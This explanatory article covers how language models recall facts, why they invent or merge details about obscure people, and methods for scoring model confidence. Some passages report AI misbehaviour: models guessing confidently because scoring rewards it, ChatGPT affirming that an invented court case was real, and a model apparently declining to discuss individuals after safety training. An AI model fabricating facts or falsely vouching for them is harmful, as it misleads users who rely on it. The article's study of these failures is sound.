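The way the probe was trained may have improved its results. Its correct examples were the model's most likely answers, while its incorrect examples came from more random sampling, so it may have learned to favour conventional-looking names as well as true ones. It was also of limited practical use, raising accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7% when Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the 1,000 answers. Adding the correct answer to the list raised accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

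### The first token of an answer

Many errors seem to arise as soon as a model starts its answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

A correct first token is also a clue. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. To allow for this, the researchers took questions where the correct first token wasn't among the model's leading candidates. They compared it with an about equally likely first token from a wrong answer of the same type, such as another city. The four models tested this way continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Models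 therefore recognise some correct answers that they wouldn't have started themselves, but the clue probably explains many of the corrections too.

Giving Llama 3.1 8B the correct token as a clue changed its answer in 74% of cases, and giving it a wrong token changed the answer in 78%, usually to another wrong answer of the right type. A user who half remembers that a name starts with "M" should therefore ask without the clue first.

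### Training a model to recall facts directly

Reinforcement learning can make facts easier to recall even when a model answers without reasoning first. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to give short answers, rewarding only correct ones. They removed any test question about the same fact as a training question, so the models couldn't have learned the answers during this training.

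| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain was about 27%. A 72-billion-parameter model also improved on Natural Questions, from 34.6% to 49.6%. Having the original models answer each question 32 times and taking the most common answer helped only slightly, because the correct answer often appeared but less often than a wrong one.

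The training mostly raised the probability of answers that the models could already give occasionally. Yang and colleagues took questions that a model had first got wrong and counted how often the correct answer appeared in 128 attempts made before the training. The trained model was right about 52% of the time when the answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times, and 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. Some correct answers in that last group may have been lucky guesses, but others were probably facts that the model had stored and almost never produced. So a fact that doesn't appear in 128 attempts isn't necessarily missing.

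The method has limits, as it brought no improvement on SimpleQA. If a model almost never answers correctly, training has few correct answers to reward, whether the facts are missing or only very hard to reach.

Training can also improve scores by teaching a model to phrase its answers in the expected way. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly before specialised training but apparently got wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the supposedly lost answers. Yang and colleagues used a grader that accepted different wordings, so phrasing is unlikely to explain most of their gains, though the models may still have learned how specific an answer to give.

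### Could the surrounding text give the answer away?

WikiProfile's test for encoding works only if the model can't work out the answer from the passage. In the Love and Money example, the passage gives the band's city, the year it formed and three of its members. A model that associates Paterson with those musicians might name him without having stored the fact that he helped form the band.

As precautions, Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off for these tasks and excluded details that were easy to guess. For example, the instructions for choosing facts rule out "South Africa" as the ending of a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg. Gemma 3 1B had encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the passages don't give the answer away.

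But a stronger model can infer more from the same passage, so Gemini 3 Pro's 98% may include some good guesses. A better check would use passages about events after a model's training ended, because the model could only answer correctly by inference. Until someone runs that check, 95% to 98% is best treated as an upper estimate of how many of the tested facts these models had stored.

The test also treats each fact as either encoded or not, but a model may have stored only part of it. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for facts that follow no pattern. If a model has B bits of memory for M facts, each with K equally likely answers, it must get some of them wrong when:

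B ÷ M < log₂ K

A birthday has 365 possible values, so storing one takes about 8.5 bits. A model with less memory than that for each birthday will get some wrong, including ones it saw in training. For those, it may have kept only enough information to make some dates more likely than others, and better prompting can't restore the rest.

### People with no Wikipedia page

WikiProfile can't show how much a model has stored about people with no Wikipedia article. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training, and even the least viewed articles in the test had at least 50 words of opening text. A local engineer named in two council reports is much more obscure than the subjects of those articles.

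Other tests leave out the same people. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) describes a test for personal facts that models have memorised, but it takes its people from Wikidata. The questions in *Inside-Out* also come from Wikidata.

Facts about people with no Wikipedia article are probably missing from models more often than the facts in WikiProfile were. Strong models may do about as badly on these people as small models do on Wikipedia facts. For Gemma 3 4B, 57% of the facts in the test were neither encoded nor known. The comparison is only a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that a leading model has the answer stored and only needs a better prompt.

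### Four checks a user can run

A user can try a simpler version of these tests in an ordinary chat, with search off and a new conversation for each attempt. The table uses the question about Josef Kittler's PhD, which GPT-4 said was from Surrey instead of Cambridge.

| Check | Sample prompt or setting | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Add context | "Josef Kittler is a researcher in pattern recognition and computer vision. He received his PhD from the University of" | The same new answer in most attempts suggests that the model has stored something |
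| Reverse the question | "Which researchers in pattern recognition received their PhDs from Cambridge?" | Kittler's name is a good sign, but its absence means little |
| Offer choices | "Did Josef Kittler receive his PhD from Edinburgh, Surrey, Cambridge or Manchester?" | The same choice each time, with the options in a different order |
| Switch on thinking | The original question with thinking on | A consistent answer where the earlier ones varied |

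The context should be short and relevant, and it shouldn't mention a possible answer such as Surrey. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that even unrelated prose in a prompt can change how much a model relies on what it has learned.

The reverse question is the weakest check here because many researchers have a Cambridge PhD. Adding that the person works at Surrey would narrow it down, but the model could then name Kittler from the Surrey clue alone. A model can also get a multiple-choice question right without having learned the fact, since guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Multiple choice also works only if the correct answer is among the options.

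If the direct answers vary, but adding context, offering choices and letting the model think all lead to the same answer, the model has probably stored a fact that is hard to reach. If the answers vary under every check, the fact is more likely to be missing or only partly stored. A model that answers Surrey every time has also stored something, but it is probably Kittler's employer rather than the fact being asked for.

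A user who doesn't know the answer can't rule out that last possibility, so the checks are more informative on facts the user has already looked up. Someone with a long list of researchers could look up 20 of them and run the checks on the ones the model gets wrong. If thinking corrects most of those errors, it is worth turning on for the rest of the list. If the model still fails with context and a choice of answers, more prompting is unlikely to help.

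## Spotting invented and mixed-up facts about little-known people

A model often answers a question even when it has never learned the fact. In 2025, OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

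Such errors take a few recurring forms, and the reasons models make them suggest which details to check first.

### Facts that appear only once

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the published version of the 2025 preprint) gives a mathematical reason to expect false answers from a model that has had only its initial training.

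Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Alan Turing worked out that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. Here, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same kinds of text would concern people whose birthdays the training text never gave. The model can't have learned those birthdays, so if it still completes such sentences with a date as often as human writers do, nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

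The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can therefore be used to estimate how many are missing from it. Models can also forget facts that appear only once, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of this result. The newer version allows for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. With a probability of at least 99%:

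error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, and E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures a narrow kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and their actual share of the text. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 8% of the time with a million examples, and at least 18% with 100 million.

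The proof assumes that all the training text is true, that users' questions match those in the training text, and that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. Dropping the first two assumptions would probably increase errors. Dropping the last could reduce them, because real facts are often related, so a guess based on someone's name or profession is sometimes right.

For chatbots, the most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. Initial training pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, but later training can raise it again. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy less well. A model that always declined to answer when unsure would be badly calibrated in this sense, but it would make no such errors. For this reason, OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The floor on the error rate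 is also an average, so it can't be used to identify which answers are false.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) investigates how a model's architecture produces hallucinations. This approach is compatible with the theorem, which holds for any architecture and gives only a minimum.

### Why later training leaves so much guessing

Developers could train models to abstain more, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that guessed at 1,000 unknown birthdays would gain about three points and make about 997 false statements. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale but may still score "I don't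 know" below a reasonable answer that contains a hallucination.

In another test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice and abstained if the two answers didn't match. With this added caution, all four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a ranking by accuracy would have placed the more careful versions lower.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. OpenAI released the cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it gave slightly fewer correct answers on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. When Mohamadi, Wang and Li announced heavy penalties for wrong answers in the prompt, leading models still almost never abstained. So if scoring is the main cause, developers have to fix the problem through training or through their choice of which model to release.

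### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

Incentives don't explain why the same model declines one question and invents an answer to another. Name recognition seems to be part of the explanation. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal numbers into patterns called features. Some features indicated whether the model recognised an entity, such as an athlete or a film.

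By artificially strengthening these features, the researchers could make a chat model decline questions about entities it recognised, or invent details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had found the features in the version of the model from before chat training, so chat training seems to have connected an existing ability to recognise names with the new behaviour of declining.

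Their experiments were only in English and used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post about similar experiments in Arabic. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but strengthening the recognition features still affected its answers. Evidently, a model can recognise a name without having correct information about what it refers to.

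In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress that default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppressed the default, and the model replied that it had no record of him. For Michael Jordan, the known-entity features were active and the model answered basketball. When they switched those features on for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

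The model can give a false answer when it only partly recognizes a name. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, which was enough to suppress the refusal even though the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. It declined to answer when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

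This is only a partial account. The researchers often had to change the features far beyond their normal range to get an effect, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. Still, the account fits a common pattern in which a model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact requested. When GPT-4 gave the wrong university for Josef Kittler's PhD, for example, it clearly had some information about him. A model may therefore invent details about a slightly known person even if it properly declines to discuss a completely unknown one.

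### Invented people, places and sources

The easiest error to define is a description of something that doesn't exist. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models to list everything they could about 100 made-up entities, such as the Valdora Strait, the Helios Prize for Digital Arts and the National Archive of Future Events. They instructed the models to return an empty list for any unfamiliar subject.

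| Model | Made-up entities it described | Statements about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 |

DeepSeek V3.2 described fewer than half of the entities but wrote an average of 45 statements about each one it described. A long, detailed answer is therefore no evidence that its subject exists. Not every statement is equally bad, since some names may have helped the models. For example, anyone can tell from the name that a "U-Bahn Dresden" would be a railway in Dresden.

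In this test, the user supplies the false name. A model can also supply one itself, as when someone asks for real engineers who warned about a dam, or attach an invented meaning to a real name. When Kalai and colleagues asked what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund listed in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and their disagreement was a warning. Comparing repeated answers can reveal many errors of this kind.

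The best way to check whether someone exists is to look for a source that identifies them independently of the model's description. A matching name isn't enough, because an invented engineer called John Miller will share his name with several real engineers.

### Details that fit the profession but not the person

More often, the answer describes a real person but includes some invented details. OpenAI's preprint gives three chatbots' answers about Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT called it "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and placed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods and placed it at Harvard in 2005. Llama gave one about learning and playing games and placed it at MIT in 2007.

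These errors are hard to notice because each answer would suit some computer scientist of Kalai's generation, and ChatGPT even had the right university and field. Readers can check whether a detail would be just as believable for one of the person's colleagues. If so, its plausibility is no evidence that it is true.

Models make the same kind of error about buildings and other works. GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to Bruce Goff, an architect who worked in Oklahoma, and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma. Giordano and Razniewski's reference text contradicted both details. The model seems to have produced a set of associations that fit together, so their consistency doesn't help the reader tell whether they are true.

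Giordano and Razniewski had 20 models describe 500 randomly chosen subjects and compared a sample of each model's statements with Wikipedia and other web pages. The sources contradicted 7% of the statements overall, ranging from 2% for GPT-5 Mini to 18% for Llama 4 Scout. Models often got basic facts wrong, such as the type of subject, its location, or a person's nationality or dates of birth and death. One model described the Belgian photographer Marie-Françoise Plissart as French, which resembles BERT's reliance, years earlier, on how names sound.

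Some wrong details are nearly right. One model gave the birth date of Mikhail Pashnin, a Russian ice hockey player, as 11 May 1986, but the reference date was 11 May 1989. The correct day and month may mean that the model had stored part of the date, but they could lead a hurried checker to accept the wrong year.

### Two people with the same name

A biography can mislead even when every statement in it is true of somebody. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) built AmbigBio, a collection of 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, they gave models five Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography.

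Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, wrote that the swimmer Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is correct, but 1970 is the year an American football coach of the same name died. In another biography, a model combined three men called John Hemming, giving the explorer and historian the school of one namesake and the physics degree of another.

The usual way of checking biographies missed these errors. FActScore, a measure from 2023, splits a text into short statements and checks each one against Wikipedia:

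FActScore = supported statements ÷ all statements

The biography of Dick Hanley scores 100% because each statement matches an article about one of the two people with that name. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, groups the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against one person's article. Under this measure, the John Hemming biography's score fell from 100% to 71%.

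Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. They also counted how many people each biography appeared to describe and how many people's facts it contained.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People it appeared to describe | People whose facts it contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
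| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote separate biographies for people who shared a name, while Llama nearly always wrote a single one and often mixed in facts about someone else. Llama had a higher FActScore than Tulu because it copied more from the passages, but it was worse at telling people apart. In an automatic evaluation, a Llama model five times larger did only slightly better.

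All these models are old, and they worked from supplied passages with titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", that told the people apart. A model answering from memory has no such titles, so it may find the task harder, but the study didn't test that. The study did find that when a model wrote about only one of several people who shared a name, it chose the one with the most page views only about half the time. So a user can't assume that an answer about a shared name is about the most famous person.

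The clearest signs that a biography merges two people are dates and places that don't fit together, such as a degree received at the age of nine or a career that continues after death. If the two people shared a period and profession, there may be no such signs. The safest way to check a biography of someone with a common name is to find one reliable source that connects several of the details. Checking each detail separately, as FActScore does, can miss a merger because the details may be true of different people.

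### One answer where sources disagree

Models also tend to give a single answer when reliable sources give two. *Blind Men and the Elephant* introduces ElephantBench, a test of 1,094 questions about such disagreements. The researchers started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text, and used a language model to find pairs of pages that contradicted each other. A second model then searched for independent support for each account, and human reviewers checked the results. The prompt told the tested models to give every value they recalled and to mention any disagreement.

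The strongest models gave both reported answers only about half the time, and results varied widely by question. Of 32 models, 18 gave both dates reported for Mother Teresa's birth, 26 and 27 August 1910, and typically explained that she was baptised on the 27th. No model gave both years reported for Mary Leakey's discovery of the Laetoli footprints, 1975 and 1978, but 25 gave one of them.

The number of web pages giving each account helps explain the difference. Models were more likely to recall something about the fact when more pages gave the more common account, but they usually gave only that account. They were more likely to give both accounts when more pages gave the less common one.

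Thinking usually helped, but it could also make a model dismiss an account it could recall without thinking. Without thinking, Qwen3.5-4B dated Marilyn Monroe's death to 5 August 1962 and mentioned that some accounts give 4 August. With thinking, it answered that no reputable source gives a different date.

Leaving out an account isn't always a mistake. One ElephantBench question is about when the video game *Kingdom Hearts Re:coded* came out in Europe. One website gives 14 January 2011 specifically for Europe, while another gives 11 January for "the west". A model that answers only 14 January may be right. ElephantBench tests whether a model recalls what sources have reported, not whether it can tell which report is correct.

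A single date in a model's answer doesn't mean the sources agree. It's worth asking "Do sources disagree about this?", but a "no" is weak evidence, since these models had received almost the same instruction.

### Are statements about famous people more reliable?

The more obscure the subject, the less reliable a model's answer to a direct question tends to be. This pattern is less dependable when the model can choose what to mention, as it can in a biography.

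FActScore was designed for biographies, but it measures only precision, so a biography consisting of one true sentence would score 100%. Giordano and Razniewski also measured coverage, the share of facts in the reference texts that the model mentioned. They asked a model for all the facts it could give about people, places, works and other subjects, and grouped the subjects by how many statements Wikidata has about them, with 200 subjects in each group.

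| Wikidata statements about the subject | GPT-5.4: precision | GPT-5.4: coverage | DeepSeek V3.2: precision | DeepSeek V3.2: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 69.0% | 34.0% | 37.4% | 35.4% |
| 20 to 49 | 64.2% | 34.0% | 42.8% | 36.8% |
| 50 or more | 62.2% | 47.2% | 48.0% | 47.2% |

Both models covered more facts about the most popular subjects. DeepSeek V3.2's precision also rose with popularity, as the simple rule predicts, but GPT-5.4's fell by about seven points. A third model, Llama 4 Scout, showed little change in either measure. The choice of model mattered more than popularity here, since GPT-5.4 was more precise about the least popular subjects than DeepSeek V3.2 was about the most popular.

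The prompt probably explains part of GPT-5.4's result, because it suggested 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects but only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Longer lists are likely to include less certain facts. Another experiment supports this explanation. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the suggested numbers, GPT-5.4's precision fell from about 66% to between 52% and 55% at the larger settings, while its coverage rose from about 21% to 27%.

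GPT-5.4 also sometimes returned an empty list instead of guessing. In a separate test of ten kinds of subject, it returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, twice as often as for any other kind. Its precision on people was 69%, but its coverage was only 13.5%. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training has made the model less likely to discuss individuals. If so, an empty answer about a person doesn't prove that the model has no information about them.

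The figures also depend on how the researchers counted errors. They counted a statement against precision if the retrieved passages didn't support it, even if nothing contradicted it. Across all the models in the main experiment, unsupported statements were about six times as common as contradicted ones, and some of the unsupported ones must have been true. Popular subjects have more written about them than the 20 web pages collected for each could cover, so true statements about them may have been marked unsupported more often. Each precision figure in the table comes from only about 500 statements, so the size of GPT-5.4's seven-point fall is uncertain, though the fall is probably real.

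By contrast, when Braslavski and colleagues had GPT-5 write about rivers, disasters and cars, Wikipedia supported far more of its statements about famous ones. These findings don't overturn the rule for direct questions. Obscurity reliably reduces how much a model can recall, but whether it also reduces the precision of a longer answer depends on how readily the model leaves out facts it can't recall and how much the prompt asks for. Someone checking a biography of a famous person should still check the minor details near the end.

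For an obscure person, a short list of specific questions is safer than "Tell me everything you know". When Giordano and Razniewski limited GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of properties from a standard web vocabulary, its precision rose from 55% to 77%, though its coverage fell by half. More thinking had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.6. From its lowest to its highest thinking setting, coverage rose from 17% to 31% and precision fell from 71% to 54%, mainly because the model answered more often.

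### Invented court cases

Legal citations are especially prone to these errors. Most court decisions are obscure, and while the names of the parties, the court and the layout follow patterns that a model learns well, the volume and page number are as arbitrary as a birthday.

In 2023, lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief that cited several decisions ChatGPT had invented. The citation for one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", included a court, a year, a volume and a page number, but the volume and page belonged to an unrelated decision. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and its answer was yes. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and courts in many countries have since dealt with similar filings.

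An invented case is only one kind of error a legal citation can contain. Each kind takes a different form and needs a different check.

| Kind of error | What it looks like in a citation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The decision doesn't exist | Look up the volume and page to see which case is there |
| Typical but false detail | The case is real, but the court, year or judge is wrong | Compare every part of the citation with the published decision |
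| Merged namesakes | The answer combines two lawsuits against the same airline | Match the docket number and date as well as the names |
| Only one account | Courts disagree on the point, but the answer gives one side | Look for later decisions that discuss the case |

A citation can pass all four checks and still be useless if the decision doesn't support the lawyer's argument, so someone has to read the decision. A web search for the name is a poor substitute. The invented case "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" now appears on many pages because so many people have written about its fabrication.

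## Measuring the model's confidence in what it recalled

Few people have time to check every detail a model recalls, and a confidence score helps them decide which answers to check first. Anyone can get a score from a chatbot by repeating the question or asking how sure it is. Developers who can see a model's probabilities or internal numbers can also calculate a score from those.

### What makes a confidence score useful

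Suppose a model names the birthplaces of five composers. Its three correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers usually judge such scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. Here the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. K, the measure of hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*, is calculated the same way, except that AUROC can compare answers to different questions.

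A tied pair counts as half. Here the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores about 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin their calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. Another way to judge scores is to see how the error rate changes with the share of questions answered. If the user accepts all five answers, 40% are wrong. If they accept only the three with the highest scores, 33% are wrong, and if they accept only the top two, none are. This shows how many answers the user must give up to reduce the error rate, but the right cutoff depends on how much harm an error would do.

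Both measures depend on the mix of questions. If half the questions are about famous people, a score that only separates famous people from obscure ones will have a good AUROC, because the model gets more of the famous ones right. But that score would be useless to someone asking only about obscure people. Most tests of confidence scores use general trivia, so the scores may work less well for obscure people than the test results suggest.

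### Asking the same question again

The simplest confidence score is the agreement rate, the share of answers that match the most common one when the same question is asked several times. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because the model may just repeat an earlier answer that is still in the conversation. The answers will vary more if the model's probability is spread over several answers than if most of it is on one.

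Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a score that groups answers by meaning, so that "Florence" and "He was born in Florence" count as the same answer. They sampled ten answers to each question and had another model check whether each answer implied the other. If both did, the answers went into the same group. They then calculated how widely the answers were spread over the groups:

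semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group. The main version of the method weights answers by the model's probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counts, which you can get from any chatbot, worked about as well. The table shows the calculation for two sets of ten answers about Conti's birthplace.

| Answers | Agreement rate | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
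|---|---|---|---|
| Florence 8, Rome 1, Naples 1 | 80% | 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 | 0.64 |
| Florence 4, Rome 3, Naples 3 | 40% | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 | 1.09 |

The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all match, to ln 10, or 2.30, when they all differ. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.28 for the first row and 0.47 for the second.

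The two scores can rank answers differently. If five answers name Florence and five name Rome, the agreement rate is 50% and the entropy is 0.69. If six name Florence and the other four each name a different city, the agreement rate rises to 60%, but the entropy also rises, to 1.23. The agreement rate is easier to interpret for someone who wants one answer. Entropy is more useful to someone planning a search, since it is low when there are only two candidates to look up.

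Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that treated every wording as a different answer. But the grouping can fail. One model gave a television service's launch date sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", and the method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

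They also tested GPT-4 on biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Software extracted 150 claims and turned each into questions, which GPT-4 answered three more times. Semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. This is one of the few tests on little-known people, but it is small, and GPT-4 is now old.

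An earlier method, from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, checks a whole passage without turning it into questions. The model writes the passage once and then 20 more times with more randomness. For each sentence in the first version, a model answers whether each of the other 20 versions supports it. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score:

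SelfCheckGPT score = sum of the 20 values ÷ 20

A high score suggests that the sentence is false. In the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages, mostly about people, and human checkers found errors in 73% of the sentences. The average scores for whole passages correlated with the human ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities.

This takes a lot of computation. A passage of eight sentences, about the average in the study, needs 20 extra passages and 160 comparisons. Using four extra passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.76. Manakul and colleagues also tried a version that needs much less computation. In each sentence, it finds the word that is rarest across all the passages, and its correlation was 0.65. Someone checking a biography by eye can do much the same by looking for names and dates that appear in only one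 version. The researchers chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure people and things.

Repeating a question still helps catch newer models' wrong answers, but only if nearly all the answers are required to match. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected seven answers to each question and at first flagged a question only if no answer appeared at least four times. This caught 5% to 18% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers on four tests, because most of its wrong answers also had a majority. In a second analysis of other models, requiring six or seven matching answers worked best. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this stricter rule caught 68% of the wrong answers, and 67% of the answers it flagged were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76. These questions required combining several facts, so the figures may differ for a simple question about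 someone's birthplace.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model for a percentage requires only one response. A suitable prompt is "In which city was the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti born? Give your best guess, then the probability that it is correct, from 0% to 100%." The wording may not matter much. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence score on 100 questions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

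A calibration table shows whether such percentages can be taken literally. It groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The figures below are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from one of two test conditions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). The test was not closed-book, so the model may be calibrated differently when it answers from memory.

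| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79% | 2 | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| 80–89% | 3 | 86.0% | 33.3% |
| 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

If the model were well calibrated, the last two columns would nearly match. The average gap between them, weighted by the number of answers in each row, is about 19 percentage points. This average is called the expected calibration error. The first two rows contain too few answers to mean much. A bigger problem is that 118 of the 123 answers are in the highest confidence range, so the stated confidence does little to show the user which ones to check. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across the ranges.

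ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average of:

(stated probability − result)²

Each answer's score is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A model that guessed among four options and always stated 25% confidence would average about 0.19, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

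The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can improve its score just by answering more questions correctly. Only a quarter of the questions tested recall, and these were unusual. One asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and some models refused such questions on copyright grounds. Stated confidence varied greatly between models, but the results don't show which model's percentages are most reliable for obscure people.

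### The probability of "true"

Researchers can show the model its own answer and measure how likely it is to call that answer true, instead of asking it for a percentage. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues named this score P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their prompt gives the question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. Getting the exact value requires access to token probabilities, but a chatbot user can estimate it by using this prompt in ten new conversations and counting how often the model picks "True".

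Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but it became reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples in the prompt. It also improved on short questions when the prompt listed five of the model's own answers and asked about one of them. For the third US president, for example, the list might contain Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. The model could then compare the candidates, including how often each appeared.

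In Farquhar's tests, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy, even though its prompts contained worked examples and lists of sampled answers. But it seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for current models. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that P(True) separated right from wrong answers well in conversations. It barely changed when someone repeated the question or agreed with the answer, but it did change when someone disagreed.

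Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They called this P(IK), for the probability that "I know". They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the fraction of correct answers as the training target. To test whether a model learned what it could answer itself, and not only which questions are generally hard, they compared two models of similar ability with different training text. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than it predicted the other's. P(IK) could save time by identifying questions that aren't worth asking, but a user can't add it to a commercial chatbot.

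### What later training does to calibration

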